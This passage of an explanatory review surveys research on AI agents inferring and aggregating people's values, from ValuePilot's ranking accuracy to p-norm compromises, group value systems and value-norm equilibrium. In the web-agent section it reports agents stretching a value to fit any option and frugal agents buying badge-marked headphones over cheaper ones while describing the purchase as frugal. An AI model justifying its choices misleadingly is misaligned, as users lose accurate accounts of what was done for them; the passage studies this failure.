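| Stretched ratings (0.95 and 0.27) | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 | 0.27 × 0.46 = 0.12 | Lock the door |

Security ranks above curiosity in both rows, but the choice changes, so an agent that has inferred only the order of someone's values can't decide cases like this one. It also needs to know how far apart the values are, and the stretching formula is a guess about that distance.

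In the experiment, 40 people rated the six values and then ranked the possible actions in 11 household scenarios. *ValuePilot* predicted their rankings with a similarity of 73.2%, compared with 69.2% for GPT-5, which received the same ratings and two other participants' answers as examples. Even random rankings score fairly high on this measure, because it averages the overlap between the two lists' first items, first two items and so on. A random order of ten actions would score 55% on average, and a random order of five would score 60%.

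The share of correct first choices is easier to interpret, and it matters more for an agent that can take only one action. *ValuePilot* got 46% right and GPT-5 got 38%. Without the person's ratings, *ValuePilot* got 32%, so knowing what people valued helped. But even with the ratings, it picked the wrong action more than half the time, and the conditions were favourable. Participants supplied the ratings, so the program didn't have to infer them. Participants were also told to rank the actions in line with their ratings. People choosing in daily life would probably follow their stated values less closely.

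### Web agents with a value or a preference

In both of these experiments, a program had already worked out which values were relevant or how each action scored. An agent on a shopping site has to work this out from what is on the page. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built copies of sites such as Amazon and Airbnb and gave four web agents 14 tasks, such as buying milk or booking a flight. The instructions included an abstract value, such as tradition or frugality, in some runs, a concrete preference, such as vegan products or cost savings, in others, and neither in a third group. The researchers analysed 427 completed runs.

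Agents with a concrete preference usually began with the matching search term or filter. Agents with an abstract value had to interpret it first, and they tended to compare more options. One agent sensibly interpreted tradition as a reason to look for family-owned or long-established cafés. Others interpreted their value so loosely that it fit whatever option they were considering. For example, one reasoned that organic milk was innovative.

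Agents that interpreted a value well sometimes still chose badly. Some said they would look for a traditional café, then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. Agents told to be frugal consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable ones without a badge cost less, and then described the purchase as frugal. GPT-4o took an average of 2.6 steps to complete a task with an abstract value when pages had promotional badges, compared with 5.9 when they didn't. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so differences between the tasks may explain some of this gap, though the effect held when the researchers controlled for the type of task. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be harder to distract.

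Agents given no value or preference still favoured cheap and highly rated products, and all the milk and headphones they chose were among the cheapest 40% of the options. If value inference fails and the agent carries on regardless, the user may get a product chosen for its low price, whether or not they care about saving money.

For a household's groceries, the agent should turn the value into a concrete rule before it opens the shop's page, for example "free-range eggs if they cost no more than €1 extra". The household can check such a rule much more easily than a weight of 0.4 on animal welfare. After filling the basket, the agent should use the rule to compare each item with the alternatives, looking at prices and labels and ignoring the badges. It should not rely on its own explanation of the choice, since the agents that bought the wrong headphones also gave explanations. If the shop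 has no free-range eggs, the rule doesn't help, and the agent has to go back to the value behind it.

### One compromise for three housemates

Many households consist of several people who rank their values differently. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, combine value systems by looking for the compromise closest to everyone's views. For each pair of values, person i gives a number Pᵢ from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the first value matters more, 0 means that the second does, and 0.5 means indifference. For a single pair, the compromise P is the number that minimises

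(Σᵢ wᵢ |Pᵢ − P|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where wᵢ is the person's influence. The exponent p expresses an ethical principle. With p = 1, the formula minimises the total disagreement, which favours the majority. Larger values of p give more weight to large disagreements, and with p = ∞ only the largest one counts, which favours whoever is worst off.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share a flat and a grocery agent, and have equal influence over the agent. They rate their preference for animal welfare over price at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

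| Rule | Compromise | Total disagreement | Largest disagreement | Value that comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (the median) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 (Cleo) | Price |
| p = ∞ (midpoint of the extremes) | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.35 (Ana and Cleo) | Animal welfare, narrowly |

People can manipulate the second rule with false reports, as they could the council's midpoint in the earlier example. If Ana claims 0 instead of 0.2, the midpoint drops to 0.45 and price comes first, as she wants. Cleo can respond by claiming 1, which raises the midpoint to 0.5 and produces a tie. Ben's answer has no effect at any stage.

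Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, recommend choosing p to suit the situation. They consider p = 1 appropriate when people broadly agree, and p = ∞ when a minority has a lot at stake. For example, few residents need stairs replaced with ramps, but the change matters enormously to those who do. They also suggest p = 1 for organisers who want to limit the influence of a small group trying to undermine the process. Leaving that judgement to the organisers is risky because they may think that anyone who disagrees with them is undermining the process, so they should at least have to choose p before they see the answers.

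With three or more values, the majority rule can fail to produce a ranking at all. Suppose the housemates add health to the list:

- Ana: price ≻ animal welfare ≻ health
- Ben: health ≻ price ≻ animal welfare
- Cleo: animal welfare ≻ health ≻ price

Two of the three people put price above animal welfare, two put animal welfare above health, and two put health above price. Lera-Leri and colleagues settle each pair separately and don't require the results to be transitive, so p = 1 would give the agent circular preferences. The agent could avoid this by using the Kemeny rule, which considers only complete rankings and picks the one with the fewest disagreements with everyone's rankings.

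People may also agree on the order of their values but disagree about what a value means. Lera-Leri and colleagues handle this by also combining people's judgments of actions, on a scale from −1 to 1. Abia and colleagues give the example of two people who both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. If they judge gun ownership at 1 and −1, the midpoint is 0. The agent's top value then gives it no guidance on guns, and neither person shares its interpretation of that value. Abia and colleagues suggest splitting such a value in two, for instance into public and private security, which requires the agent to return to value identification.

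### Separate value systems for separate groups

A compromise may fit nobody well. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that allows several agreements instead of one. Everyone states how far they will move from their own position, and the program connects people whose views lie within each other's limits. Connected people then move step by step towards a shared position, and a connection breaks if it would take someone past their limit.

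In this model, the more a person cares about a value, the larger the penalty for changing their judgment on it. If they give the value a weight of ω, moving their judgment of an option on that value by x carries a penalty of (x / (1 − ω))². Suppose two friends planning a trip both give a private car 3 out of 7 for safety, but safety has a weight of 0.6 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Moving that judgment by one point carries a penalty of 6.25 for the first friend and about 2.04 for the second, so their agreement will end up closer to the first friend's view.

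If no housemate will move more than 0.2, Ana and Ben can meet at 0.25 while Cleo stays at 0.9. The agent can then buy two kinds of eggs, one for each group. But the flat has only one thermostat, and a municipality can't both build a wind farm on a hill and leave the hill empty, so somebody still has to combine the groups' positions for shared decisions.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on data from a Participatory Value Evaluation and a European values survey, and report that it suited individuals much better than a single compromise did. Some of that improvement is automatic, because a small group can always be fitted at least as well as a large one, and a group of one can be fitted perfectly, so the useful question is how few groups are enough.

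*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) builds that trade-off into its method. Everyone in the society shares one grounding function, as in the route-planning model, but each group has its own value weights and its own policy for what to do in every situation. The program asks people to compare pairs of action sequences, both on each value and overall. It puts each person in the group whose weights best explain their answers, adjusts the weights and the grounding function, and repeats. It also asks about new sequences based on what it has learned so far.

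To decide how many groups to keep, the program tries to minimise

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness).

Representativeness is the average share of comparisons on which a group's value system agrees with its members. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree, so it is low if the program has put people who hardly differ into separate groups.

The researchers tested this on two simulated societies. One was a smaller version of the earlier firefighter simulation, with 15 firefighters who had five value systems. The full method usually found four groups and sometimes five, with a representativeness of 0.968 and a conciseness of 0.049, for a score of 0.032 / 1.049 ≈ 0.03. An earlier version that asked no further questions found too few groups. Those groups were more distinct (conciseness 0.163) but described their members less well (representativeness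 0.915), for a score of about 0.07. In the other society, 28 drivers had 14 value systems that weighed reaching the destination, safety and comfort. The method found four to six groups, with a lower representativeness of 0.908.

These results show that the program can find groups among simulated agents who answer consistently and agree on what the values mean. Real residents don't reliably do either, and the method cannot account for the two people who disagree about guns. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also note that it needs more data about a new person than some other methods. A group's weights could still be a useful first guess about a personal agent's new user. The agent could average them with that user's own choices, as it would a value profile.

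### Rules that no longer fit people's values

Groups also follow norms, such as a house rule that the shared budget pays for the cheapest eggs. A norm that once suited everyone may stop doing so as members come and go or their values change. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, propose that systems of people and agents should watch for such mismatches. They use "value-norm equilibrium" to mean the state in which norms fit members' values. When a norm no longer fits, the organisation can revise it, or members can reflect on their values and perhaps change them.

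The proposal is a research agenda with no tested method yet. It would need a measure of mismatch, and counting violations isn't enough. If Cleo keeps buying her own free-range eggs, the house rule may need changing, but if she complies, she may agree with the rule or just be tired of arguing. Ajmeri and colleagues want measures that separate these cases and thresholds for when a mismatch should prompt a change.

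Influencing members' values is riskier than changing the rule. An organisation has a reason to influence them whenever changing the rule would be expensive, and it may control the agents that prompt people to reflect. Ajmeri and colleagues want reflection to respect autonomy and pluralism, but they leave open how to ensure that. A sensible default would be for the agents to report the mismatch to everyone and first propose a change to the rule. In the flat, that change could simply be to let Cleo pay the difference.
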